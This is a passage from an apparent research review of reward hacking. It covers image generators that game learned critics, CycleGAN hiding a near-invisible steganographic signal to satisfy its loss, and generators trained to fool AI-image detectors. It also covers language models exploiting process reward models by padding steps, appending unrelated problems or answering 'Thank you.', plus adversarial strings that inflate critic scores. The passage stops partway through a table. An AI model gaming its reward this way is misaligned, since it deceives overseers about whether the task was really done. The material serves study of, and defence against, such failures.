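All four Janus-Pro runs also produced malformed structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether critics notice such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human judges found an artefact in only one. The table shows how often each critic gave the image without the artefact the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing would give 0.50.

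| Critic | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
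| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

(ArtifactReward is the researchers' own critic, described below.)

HPS did little better than random guessing. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score in about 60% of pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and scored the sound image higher in 46 of the other 59, so it usually fails to detect flaws but isn't biased towards them.

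In one pair of images, one is sound and the other is flawed, but both contain the wooden table and fabric hat that the prompt requests, and Grounding DINO gives both a score of 1.0. If these two images formed a GRPO group, both advantages would be zero and the detector's reward would provide no training signal. HPS scores the flawed image slightly higher, at 0.2893 compared with 0.2878 for the sound one. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, this difference of 0.0015 would become advantages of +1 for the flawed image and −1 for the sound one, and training would reinforce the flawed image as strongly as if it were far better.

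### A critic for malformed structures

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to catch these flaws. It consists of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and a carefully worded question. They began by asking whether the image has any unrealistic-looking artefacts, and tested the question on about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure then reviewed a sample of the wrong answers, wrote down what had gone wrong, proposed better questions and kept the ones that worked best. An example of the result tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

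$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The next table shows how adding this reward affected each run's realism score on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. Janus-Pro comes in two sizes, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
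| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

A flawed critic can apparently still improve a weak generator while making a better one worse. In the results without ArtifactReward, every reward improved the smaller model's realism, and even training on the detector alone raised it from 0.355 to 0.410. The larger model started with more realistic images, and the same detector reward lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.517. HPS lowered it further, to 0.475. Each figure comes from a single run.

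Hong and colleagues describe the malformed structures as a loophole that the generator exploits, which would suggest that training makes them more common. But training with the critics seems to have left them about as common as before. EvalAlign, another of their benchmarks, uses a model fine-tuned on human annotations to rate how faithful images are to reality. The smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 on it before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after the four runs.

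With ArtifactReward added, the EvalAlign scores rose to between 0.876 and 0.930, and realism on WISE rose in every run. The images from HPS training lost some of their exaggerated colour and scored lower for beauty. But Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to choose the question, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high. The benchmark judges were also all models, which may share some of Qwen2.5-VL's blind spots.

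ArtifactReward gives only one score for the whole image. Its advantage over HPS therefore comes from asking about flaws, not from locating them.

### A hidden signal in a street map

A person can see an oversaturated sky or a warped racket. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a trick that was nearly invisible. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

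CycleGAN trains two generators together. In this experiment, $F$ turned aerial photographs into street maps, and $G$ turned maps into aerial photographs. One discriminator judged whether the maps looked real and another judged the photographs. The training photographs weren't paired with the matching maps, so a *cycle-consistency loss* kept the two generators in step:

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

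Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. A photograph turned into a map and back should come out unchanged. In principle this is impossible, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the photographs came back almost unchanged. In one case, the map showed a white roof with black dots as plain grey, but $G$ restored the dots exactly.

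Chu and colleagues suspected that the map contained the missing details in a form too faint to see. When they amplified the local contrast, areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern that real maps lacked. They then tested how the pattern worked:

- They added random noise to the map. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so the information was in the fine detail.
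- They saved the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail. This destroyed the restored photograph.
- They edited a tree into a grass field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees. The changes extended far beyond the places where the trees stood.

A signal too weak to see, added to any map, could also make $G$ produce almost any chosen photograph. The signal is an adversarial perturbation, like the ones that fool image classifiers. As training continued, a weaker signal was enough, which means that $G$ was becoming more sensitive to hidden patterns.

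This growing sensitivity makes the trick different from fooling a discriminator. A discriminator is trained against the generator, whereas $F$ and $G$ were both trained to lower the same loss. $F$ learned to write a hidden pattern that $G$ learned to read, which let them satisfy a loss that they couldn't have satisfied in the way its designers intended. $F$ was also trained against the map discriminator, but this didn't remove the pattern.

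Updating a critic during training therefore helps only if the critic's objective opposes the generator's exploits. The auxiliary classifier that Johnson and colleagues used can cooperate with the generator in the same way.

### Fooling a classifier without better images

Pathak and Dufour's *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* trained StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes realistic faces, to fool both its usual discriminator and a frozen classifier that could identify faces from earlier StyleGAN2 generators. The generator learned to do this early in training. The table shows the share of its images that other classifiers, not used in its training, still recognised as generated.

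| Unseen classifier | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | To fool Inception-v3 | To fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2 are three standard network designs. A generator that could fool one ResNet-50 classifier could fool nearly all other ResNet-50 classifiers, but Inception-v3 classifiers still detected about half of its images. A generator that could fool one classifier built on MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three, was much less able to fool others of that design. Pathak and Dufour suggest that each MobileNetV2 classifier learns only some of the signs of a fake, so two of them may rely on different signs.

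Image quality hardly changed. The average FID was 36.98 for ordinary StyleGAN2 generators and between 36.39 and 36.83 in four further rounds of training against classifiers, and the researchers saw no difference by eye. The generators had apparently replaced one set of invisible regularities with another, since newly trained classifiers could identify most of the new images. A much smaller GAN trained on handwritten digits couldn't make this substitution, and its digits degraded before it could fool classifiers it hadn't trained against.

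This is almost pure gaming, because the generator fooled the classifier while its images got neither better nor worse. The table also shows that a second ResNet-50 classifier, held out from the generator's training, was almost as easy to fool as the first. A held-out judge is more informative if it has a different design, and preferably different training data too.

### Training against detectors of generated images

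In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev to fool detectors of generated images. They aimed to improve image quality by removing what they call "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens". They used GRPO with three frozen critics. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, detects visible signs such as greasy skin and malformed hands. OmniAID detects subtler statistical traces, such as abnormal noise. A version of CLIP checks that the image still matches the prompt. RealGen standardises each critic's scores within the group before adding them, so no critic dominates merely because its scores vary more.

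The table gives the results in percent. The first three rows show the average probability each detector gave that an image was real. For the fourth, GPT-5 assessed single images for common artefacts. For the last, it compared a generated image with a real photograph and chose the more realistic one, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

| Judge | Used in training? | FLUX.1-dev | Trained on PickScore | Trained on HPS | Trained on detectors |
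|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.91 | – | – | 70.59 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.32 | – | – | 37.85 |
| Effort | No | 14.85 | 12.75 | 11.46 | 31.71 |
| GPT-5, single images | No | 43.03 | 45.15 | 39.00 | 92.79 |
| GPT-5, against real photographs | No | 12.61 | 22.96 | 19.12 | 43.41 |

The gains do carry over to Effort, a held-out detector that Ye and colleagues describe as unrelated to the two in the reward. Its average score more than doubled to 31.71%, which is still low. Training on preference scores slightly lowered Effort's score, in line with the fall in real-image probability that Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured after Flow-GRPO. After training on the detectors, the generator's images scored about the same as before on PickScore and slightly higher on newer versions of HPS, so the gain in realism didn't lower predicted preference.

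It is less clear whether people would agree. The main results use GPT-5 in place of human judges, and the human evaluation appears only in a supplement. The two GPT-5 rows aren't independent, and GPT-5's instructions for judging single images directed it to the kinds of visible fault that Forensic-Chat checks for. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator, mainly on real photographs, before using GRPO. This fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement over FLUX.1-dev. The runs on PickScore and HPS are a fairer comparison, provided they began from the same fine-tuned model.

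The complete RealGen system also has a language model that rewrites the prompt. It was trained on the same detectors and learned to add scenic details, small imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". This raised the win rate against real photographs to 50.15%.

It isn't certain why RealGen's images improved by held-out measures when StyleGAN2's didn't improve by FID. A critic that checks for greasy skin is harder to satisfy without changing the skin, and two different detectors are harder to satisfy than one. RealGen's reinforcement learning also lasted only about 230 steps, which left less time to find tricks. StyleGAN2 learned from the classifier's gradient, while RealGen learned only from scores.

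### Does access to the gradient invite more gaming?

Many researchers suspect that training a generator by differentiating through a reward model increases the risk of reward hacking. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), for example, lists this among the method's drawbacks but does not test it. The reasoning is that the gradient leads the generator directly to a critic's weaknesses, while reinforcement learning can find them only by sampling.

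Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, came closest to a direct test. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with five methods, using the same prompts and ImageReward as the critic. ReFL and DRaFT (Clark and colleagues) differentiate through the critic. Reinforcement learning, RAFT and the reward-weighted method use only the critic's scores. The last two train the generator to imitate its own images, favouring those with high scores. Five people judged each comparison between the reinforcement-learning model's images and a rival's, across 400 prompts.

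| Method | Uses the critic's gradient? | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | Rank in human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (before training) | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL reached by far the highest reward, but people ranked it fourth. Images from both gradient-based methods often had high-frequency noise and too much detail, the sort of flaws the hypothesis predicts. RAFT, which doesn't use the gradient, came last, but its training had diverged.

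Gradient methods such as DRaFT tend to raise the reward faster, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. A generator that has raised its reward further is more likely to produce images that the critic overrates, whatever the training method. ReFL's poor rank may therefore reflect its higher reward. That can't explain DRaFT's rank, because DRaFT and reinforcement learning ended with nearly the same reward and people still preferred reinforcement learning.

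Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The reinforcement-learning run also kept training on real images with the original denoising loss, which Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues added to prevent over-optimisation. This safeguard could have produced some or all of the advantage.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked at the mechanism instead. They measured how *sharp* the critic is around the generator's images, meaning how far its score $r$ falls after a tiny step of size $\rho$ in the most damaging direction:

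$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

High sharpness means that the score depends on details too small to matter to a person. While DRaFT trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was part of the reward. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because any two quantities that drift during a training run will be correlated.

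The remedy that Kim and Sim tested provides better evidence that fragile gradients are part of the problem. Before computing the gradient, they shift the image slightly in the direction that lowers its score most, and make a similar shift to the generator's weights. The generator then gains less from improvements that a tiny change would undo. With AlignProp, another gradient-based method, ordinary training raised HPS, the reward, from 23.57 to 24.93 on one set of prompts but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a sign of gaming. With the remedy, HPS rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Since the reward rose further than in ordinary training, the remedy didn't work simply by holding training back. But the paper doesn't compare gradient methods with reinforcement learning, and its human study had only 17 participants.

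In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame two other causes: weak critics and setting the same target score for every prompt. When tested on pairs of images that people had compared, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two stronger models about 88%. A shared target causes trouble when it is out of reach. If the best possible image for a prompt scores 0.7 and the target is 0.9, the generator can close the gap only by fooling the critic. Their method sets each prompt's target using the best of 50 images generated for it beforehand.

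The generator still learned by differentiating through its critics, yet ten annotators preferred its images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons. Access to the gradient therefore doesn't always lead to gaming. However, GPT-4o checked the images at intervals, and at the first signs of collapse it removed the responsible critic and returned training to an earlier checkpoint.

Generators can also game a critic when they learn only from its scores. Janus-Pro's garish colours and the missing backgrounds under GenEval both came from reinforcement learning, even though GenEval has no useful gradient to exploit. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) reports grid patterns and unbalanced colours in images from earlier GRPO methods. The details of the algorithm also matter. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) changed Flow-GRPO's clipping rule and got better image-quality scores from models not used as the reward, with almost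 the same GenEval score (0.95 against 0.94).

The evidence favours a narrower version of the hypothesis, that differentiating through a critic probably makes gaming faster and fine-grained noise more likely. Generators learn crude tricks of style and composition with or without this method. None of these papers reports a fair test, which would give both methods the same generator, critic, prompts and safeguards, and have people compare the images at equal reward.

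## How do language models exploit step-level rewards?

A language model that trains too long on a learned reward tends to get worse at what the reward was meant to measure, even as its score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for critics that score whole answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They trained smaller critics on this model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained generators on the smaller critics' scores.

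Those scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the generator has drifted from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance, the whole improvement is gone. Larger critics and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not raise the gold score at any given distance.

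The fall in the gold score suggests that the critic is less reliable on unusual outputs. Simple random errors in the critic would not produce this curve. If the critic's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as fast as the critic's but never fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

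A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training needs a formula to combine those scores. The formula can reward bad answers even when every score is right. To find out whether the formula or the reward model is at fault, one can ask whether gaming would still increase the reward if every step in the same answers were scored correctly. If it would, the formula is at fault, and a better one can remove the incentive. If not, the reward model is at fault, and combining its scores differently can't correct its misjudgements.

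### Adding up the step scores

Reinforcement learning normally values a choice by the sum of the rewards that follow it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this convention as the main cause of gaming when language models train on step scores. The invented scores below show the problem. The padding consists of five restatements of known facts, each scoring 0.95.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
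|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with padding | The same, and five of 0.95 | 7.35 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 | 1.00 | −0.7 |
| Wrong, with padding | The same, and five of 0.95 | 5.75 | −0.7 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, a wrong answer padded with restatements can score higher than a short correct one. Even a perfect critic wouldn't prevent this, because the restatements are correct. Padding gains nothing if the reward is the minimum step score, since extra steps can't raise the minimum.

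The sum also affects which steps training reinforces. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a nine-step solution begins with three planning steps, followed by a calculation that contains errors. The critic scores the steps 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The scores from the first step to the end add up to +2.54, so training reinforces the opening of a wrong solution. The scores from the fourth step, where the calculation begins, to the end add up to −0.17, so training discourages that step although it is correct.

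A generator trained with step-level rewards can learn to plan without calculating. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one of Cheng and colleagues' models wrote seven steps of advice about which identities to use, then stopped without working anything out.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, the return for that step is

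$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

In the example, the seventh step is the worst. The first seven steps each get −0.70 and the last two get 0. Training therefore discourages the plan along with the error it led to, much as it would if a program had rejected the final answer.

PURE approximates this rule by rescaling the scores, so that ordinary code for adding rewards still works:

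$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

The lowest score gets most of the weight when the temperature $T$ is small. With the paper's value of $T = 0.1$, the nine rescaled scores add up to −0.66, close to the lowest score of −0.70.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with both formulas. With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

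However, using the minimum can reward stopping early. If the generator had stopped after the three planning steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a generator that often makes mistakes can score higher by attempting less.

### Splitting and merging steps

The generator also controls how many steps an answer has, and some reward formulas depend on that number. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the reward at every step. The baseline was the average reward per step in other answers to the same problem. If the baseline is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.8, an answer with two steps keeps 0.6, while one with six steps keeps 0.2.

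The generator learned to write each solution as a single long step by leaving out the blank lines that separated steps, so the critic had only one step to score. Cheng and colleagues removed this bias with a baseline averaged over tokens, which they subtracted only once from each return.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found similar problems with a different kind of critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. To label the critic's training data without people or known answers, they had another model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They then trained a generator with GRPO, using four formulas to turn the critic's output into a reward.

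| Formula | How the generator gamed it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Added an unrelated problem that it could solve | Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it |
| Step average: 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split the solution into more steps | No specific remedy |
| Selective: the verdict's advantage, kept only at steps whose marks agree with it | Wrote more and more steps | A penalty on steps |
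| Global: 80% the verdict's advantage, 20% an advantage from step rewards divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution in one step | A penalty on steps |

(Rahman and colleagues report the last two failures for versions without a penalty on steps, but don't define the penalty.)

Under the step average, a generator can raise its reward by adding correct steps, which dilute an error. If one step in five is wrong and the verdict is favourable, the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 4/5, or 0.92. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.6 + 0.4 × 19/20, or 0.98. In one example, the generator solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both answers were right, but the later solution included extra steps, such as a remark that one must first understand the problem. A perfect critic would also have marked these steps correct, so the flaw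 is in the reward formula.

The global formula has the opposite bias. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and the other with ten. The single step has a reward of 1 and each of the ten has 0.1. The formula subtracts the mean of all eleven rewards (0.18) from each one, divides by their standard deviation (0.26), and adds up the results from each step to the end of its solution. This gives the single step an advantage of +3.16 and the first of the ten steps −3.16. The longer solution does worse because the formula subtracts the mean from it ten times, much like the per-step baseline that Cheng and colleagues abandoned.

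The selective formula's failure has more to do with the critic. The formula is meant to reinforce only the correct steps of accepted solutions and discourage only the incorrect steps of rejected ones. As the solutions grew longer, the critic missed most of their errors. Nearly every step of an accepted solution then kept its advantage, so the selection had little effect.

With the safeguards in place, the selective formula scored highest, averaging 44.0% on three mathematics benchmarks. The global formula and the verdict alone both reached about 41%, and the step average scored lowest of the four formulas. Training on checked final answers reached 38%. Using the step marks directly therefore raised the average by about three points compared with using a single verdict.

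Having the critic reason about each step helped more. The generator reached 33.5% when the reward came from a critic that gave only a verdict, and 34.0% when the critic marked steps without explaining its reasoning. As with the U-Net discriminator, much of the benefit of judging parts separately came from having a better critic.

### When the critic's scores are wrong

The generator that added an unrelated problem was exploiting the critic, since a perfect critic would have rejected its answers. In one case, the question was how many minutes a walk would take, and the right answer was 204. The generator answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, which was not part of the question. The critic judged the matrix calculation and gave the full reward of 1.

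Without the format rule, both step-level critics were giving full rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The critic that gave only a verdict failed in the same way at about training step 400. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on step scores, though it appeared sooner with them. The format rule blocks the exploit but doesn't improve the critic's judgement, so this approach works only when developers have already identified the exploit.

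In PURE's most persistent failure, the generator replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and the critic scored these replies highly. With the minimum rule, this began at training step 270, when the reward from step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on step scores alone.

The researchers attribute this exploit to the critic's design. The critic scores each step from left to right without access to later steps, so it gives a harmless opening remark a high score even when that remark is the whole answer. Using the minimum step score doesn't help, because an answer with only one step, scored high, still gets a high score overall. A rule against very short answers would catch "Thank you." but not a long answer that avoids the problem.

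The rewards used to train critics can be gamed in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two answers, critique them and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice isn't enough, because a model can guess right for bad reasons. In their tests, even strong commercial models often backed correct choices with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same points as human ones, as judged by another language model.

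Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by *recall*, the share of the human points that the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques. If people made two points and the model makes twelve that include both, recall is 100%, however bad the other ten are. To correct this fault in the formula, they replaced recall with F1, which also takes into account *precision*, the share of the model's points that match a human one. Here precision is 2/12, so F1 is only 0.29, below the 0.5 needed to earn the process reward.

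After longer training, the model also raised its process reward by repeating identical critiques. Its outputs became very long, and its choices between answers got worse.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition earned the reward, but a judge that counts every copy as a new match would explain it. Suppose people made two points and the model makes three, of which one matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/3, and F1 is 0.40. If the model repeats the matching point four more times and the judge counts each copy, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59, enough to earn the reward. The error is in the judge's counting, not the F1 formula. Wang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

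### Testing the critics directly

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how robust two open families of process reward models are. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which comes in two sizes, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score is the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so the lowest step score is the reward.

They first edited existing solutions or their questions and measured how much the reward changed. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution shouldn't affect its reward, but each of the other edits should lower it a lot.

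| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both critics ignored rewording, as they should. But Skywork's barely reacted to false assumptions, and Qwen's hardly noticed when the question was missing. (The paper also describes Skywork's critic as reliably penalising unrelated questions, which is hard to reconcile with an average of −0.20.)

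In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the critics' gradients to search for short strings of text that would raise the rewards of flawed solutions. Strings of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork critic's average reward from 0.24 to 0.95, and worked nearly as well on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork critic's average reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The search failed against Qwen's critic, whose rewards fell. The minimum rule may explain this failure, because raising one step's score doesn't help if another step's score stays low. Each search used only eight solutions, so these figures are rough.

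In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a small generator on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a critic's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork critic, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

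That sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score is high. The critic that had best resisted the artificial strings failed completely when the generator could respond without attempting the problem. PURE also used the lowest step score, but its training stayed stable for much longer. One likely reason is that its generators could solve many of their training problems, so real attempts often scored well. The small generator could solve almost none of the AIME problems, so nearly every real attempt risked a low reward. This makes the test harsher than typical training, and the low accuracy is partly due to the generator's limited ability.

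Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain with Skywork's critic came from style. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. When they reworded the trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, a drop equal to 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but the low accuracy shows that most of it didn't come from correct solutions either.

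In the first test, rewording had hardly affected the larger Skywork critic. The difference in results may be partly due to the critics' different sizes. But training also selects any phrasing that a critic overrates, and ordinary solutions may rarely contain such phrasing. Style can therefore have little effect on a critic's scores for existing solutions and still raise them substantially during training.

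### What checking final answers adds

In mathematics, checking final answers is a partial remedy. Cheng and colleagues trained three generators with and without these checks, using the minimum rule for the step scores. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the five benchmarks. In the last column, all problems had step scores but only a tenth had known answers.

| Generator | Before training | Step scores only | Answer checks only | Both |
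|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores alone worked about as well as training with answer checks alone, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. (The reported average of 49.3 may be an error, since the five scores behind it average 48.3.) But these scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect the model's later collapse into replies like "Thank you."

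Adding a few answer checks prevented that collapse in the main experiments and gave the best average for every generator. The size of the benefit is less certain, because for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 of the 5 points gained over answer checks alone came from one small benchmark, AMC23.

Training could fail even when a program checked the final answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, no answer the program accepted was highly repetitive. At step 361, some long, repetitive answers passed because their final results were right, and training reinforced the repetition along with the result. Five updates later, both rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply.

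The program checked only the result, and the step-level critic's training data contained no such repetition, so neither penalised it. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving no reward to answers in which a measure detected repeated text. The generator learned to repeat itself in different words, which the measure couldn't detect, and training still collapsed.

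## Does finer feedback, or a critic that keeps learning, prevent gaming?

Blocking exploits one at a time doesn't stop the generator from finding new ones. Researchers have proposed two more general defences. The first is to use a critic that can locate faults, on the theory that generators game critics because critics overlook local faults. The second is to keep retraining the critic on the generator's outputs, so that no exploit works for long.

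### A critic trained on damaged regions

*FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes the first argument in the context of *super-resolution*, the task of turning a small, degraded photograph into a large, sharp one. The usual critics for this task are image-quality models such as CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to give a picture a single score. When Liu and colleagues trained generators with CLIP-IQA as the critic, its score rose, but the images developed local artefacts and a painted look. CLIP-IQA also gave similarly high scores to a photograph and a subtly damaged copy of it.

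Their critic, FinPercep-RM, adds a decoder to CLIP-IQA. The decoder draws a defect map $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the map then helps to determine the overall score:

$$S = \text{MLP}\big(f \odot \text{resize}(M)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the grid of features that CLIP-IQA extracts from the image, $\odot$ multiplies it by the resized map at each position, and MLP is a small network that turns the result into a score. A feature with a value of 0.6 becomes 0.54 where the map is 0.9, and 0.03 where the map is 0.05. The score therefore depends mainly on the regions marked as damaged. All images whose maps are zero everywhere would get the same score, so the critic may have trouble ranking images in which it finds no damage.

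Training the decoder requires images with known local damage. Liu and colleagues degraded photographs from the internet, restored them with several super-resolution models, and pasted regions of the restored versions into the originals. Some regions were random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects. The resulting dataset, FGR-30k, contains 30,000 images. The method resembles CutMix and LabelMix, which also mix real and generated regions.

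The correct map for each image combines its differences from the original photograph in pixel values and in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Maps made this way avoid the disagreement among annotators that limits hand-drawn maps. However, they measure how far each region differs from the photograph, not how bad it looks, so convincing grass would still count as damage if its blades were in different places.

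A further loss trains the overall score to rank three versions of each picture:

$$\max\big(0,\, m_1 - (S_{\text{mixed}} - S_{\text{restored}})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m_2 - (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{mixed}})\big)$$

The original should score at least $m_2$ higher than the mixed image, and the mixed image should score at least $m_1$ higher than the fully restored one. If both margins are 0.1 and the scores are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the first gap is large enough but the second is 0.05 too small, so the loss is 0.05.

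The generator receives only the overall score, not the map, so any benefit must come from what the critic learned by locating damage, as with the discriminators that judge every pixel.

### Introducing the finer critic in stages

When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on the complete critic from the start, the reward oscillated and training was unstable. They attribute this to penalties for minor local faults, which make the reward change abruptly. They instead trained the generator on three versions of the critic in turn: plain CLIP-IQA, then CLIP-IQA with a small decoder, then a version with a larger decoder and adjustable layers in the encoder. A loss ties the critic's score for each original photograph to its CLIP-IQA score, which keeps the scale similar across stages.

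They call this co-evolution, but the critic learns only from FGR-30k, unlike a GAN's discriminator, which trains on the generator's newest outputs. If the generator found a new exploit, the later stages would detect it only by chance.

The table shows results for DiT4SR, one of three generators tested, on 250 low-quality photographs. MUSIQ and MANIQA are frozen image-quality models.

| Training | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
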